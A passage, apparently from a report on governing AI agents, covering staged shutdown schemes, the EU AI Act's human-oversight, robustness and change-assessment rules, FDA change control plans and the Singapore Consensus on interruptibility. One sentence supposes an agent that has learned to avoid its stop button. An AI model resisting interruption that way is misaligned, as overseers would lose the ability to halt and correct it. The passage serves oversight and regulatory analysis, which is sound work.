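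Operators can also stop an agent in stages. Bengio and colleagues describe a scheme from IBM that first limits how often an agent can use its tools, then cuts off sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down permanently only in critical cases. Milder steps do less damage if the alarm is false, so operators can use them earlier.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these measures compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The system must also help them stay aware that they may trust it too much.

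Article 14 doesn't define a safe state, set a response time or limit how many systems one person may oversee. It also doesn't mention what a system may learn from being stopped. A regulator could argue that people can't effectively oversee an agent that has learned to avoid its stop button, but the text leaves this to interpretation.

Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the example of a recruitment tool that learns only from candidates it has put forward. If it wrongly rejects a group of people, it never receives the evidence that would correct it. An agent that stops exploring too early has the same problem, so this duty may sometimes require more exploration. The article doesn't specify how much risk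 to applicants or patients would be acceptable for that purpose.

An agent that keeps learning after release may also change enough to count as a new product that needs a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that changes from continued learning don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed at the start. The binding rule, Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires the technical documentation to include these changes. This works well for planned adjustments within tested limits, but it is much less clear how a provider could determine in advance what an agent will learn from its users. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that the intended purpose and risk class of agentic systems can be hard to establish.

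None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet, because an amending regulation postponed them in July 2026. Articles 14 and 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation moved machinery under separate rules, to which the European Commission must add equivalent requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

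The Act will cover most high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. For an agent that updates every week, coverage depends largely on whether a long series of small updates counts as a significant change in design.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its first application. The plan should describe the intended changes, explain how they will be developed, tested and introduced, and assess their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance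 on AI for Medical Devices*).

Under the plan, the manufacturer commits to tests before it knows their results, which addresses the loss of evidence after an update. For example, it could promise to retrain a scan-reading program on new images and release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one on a fixed set of scans. But the plan covers only changes the manufacturer foresees, and some changes still need a new application. The current guidance, from August 2025, contains recommendations, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that such documents don't create legally enforceable responsibilities.

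The Singapore Consensus also isn't law, but its interruptibility principle requires a stop button, tamper-proof controls and a way to reverse an agent's actions. Bengio and colleagues divide the work among several parties. Developers build the controls as privileges of the surrounding system, outside the agent's reasoning. The organisation using the agent decides how serious a problem must be before someone intervenes. The user's organisation, the platform provider or both are responsible for undoing the agent's effects, depending on who controls the computers it runs on.

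The principle doesn't cover what to do about irreversible effects or how an agent should learn from an interruption. Bengio and colleagues also don't resolve how to assess agents that improve themselves in use. They call such an agent a "moving target" because its properties keep changing after any assessment.
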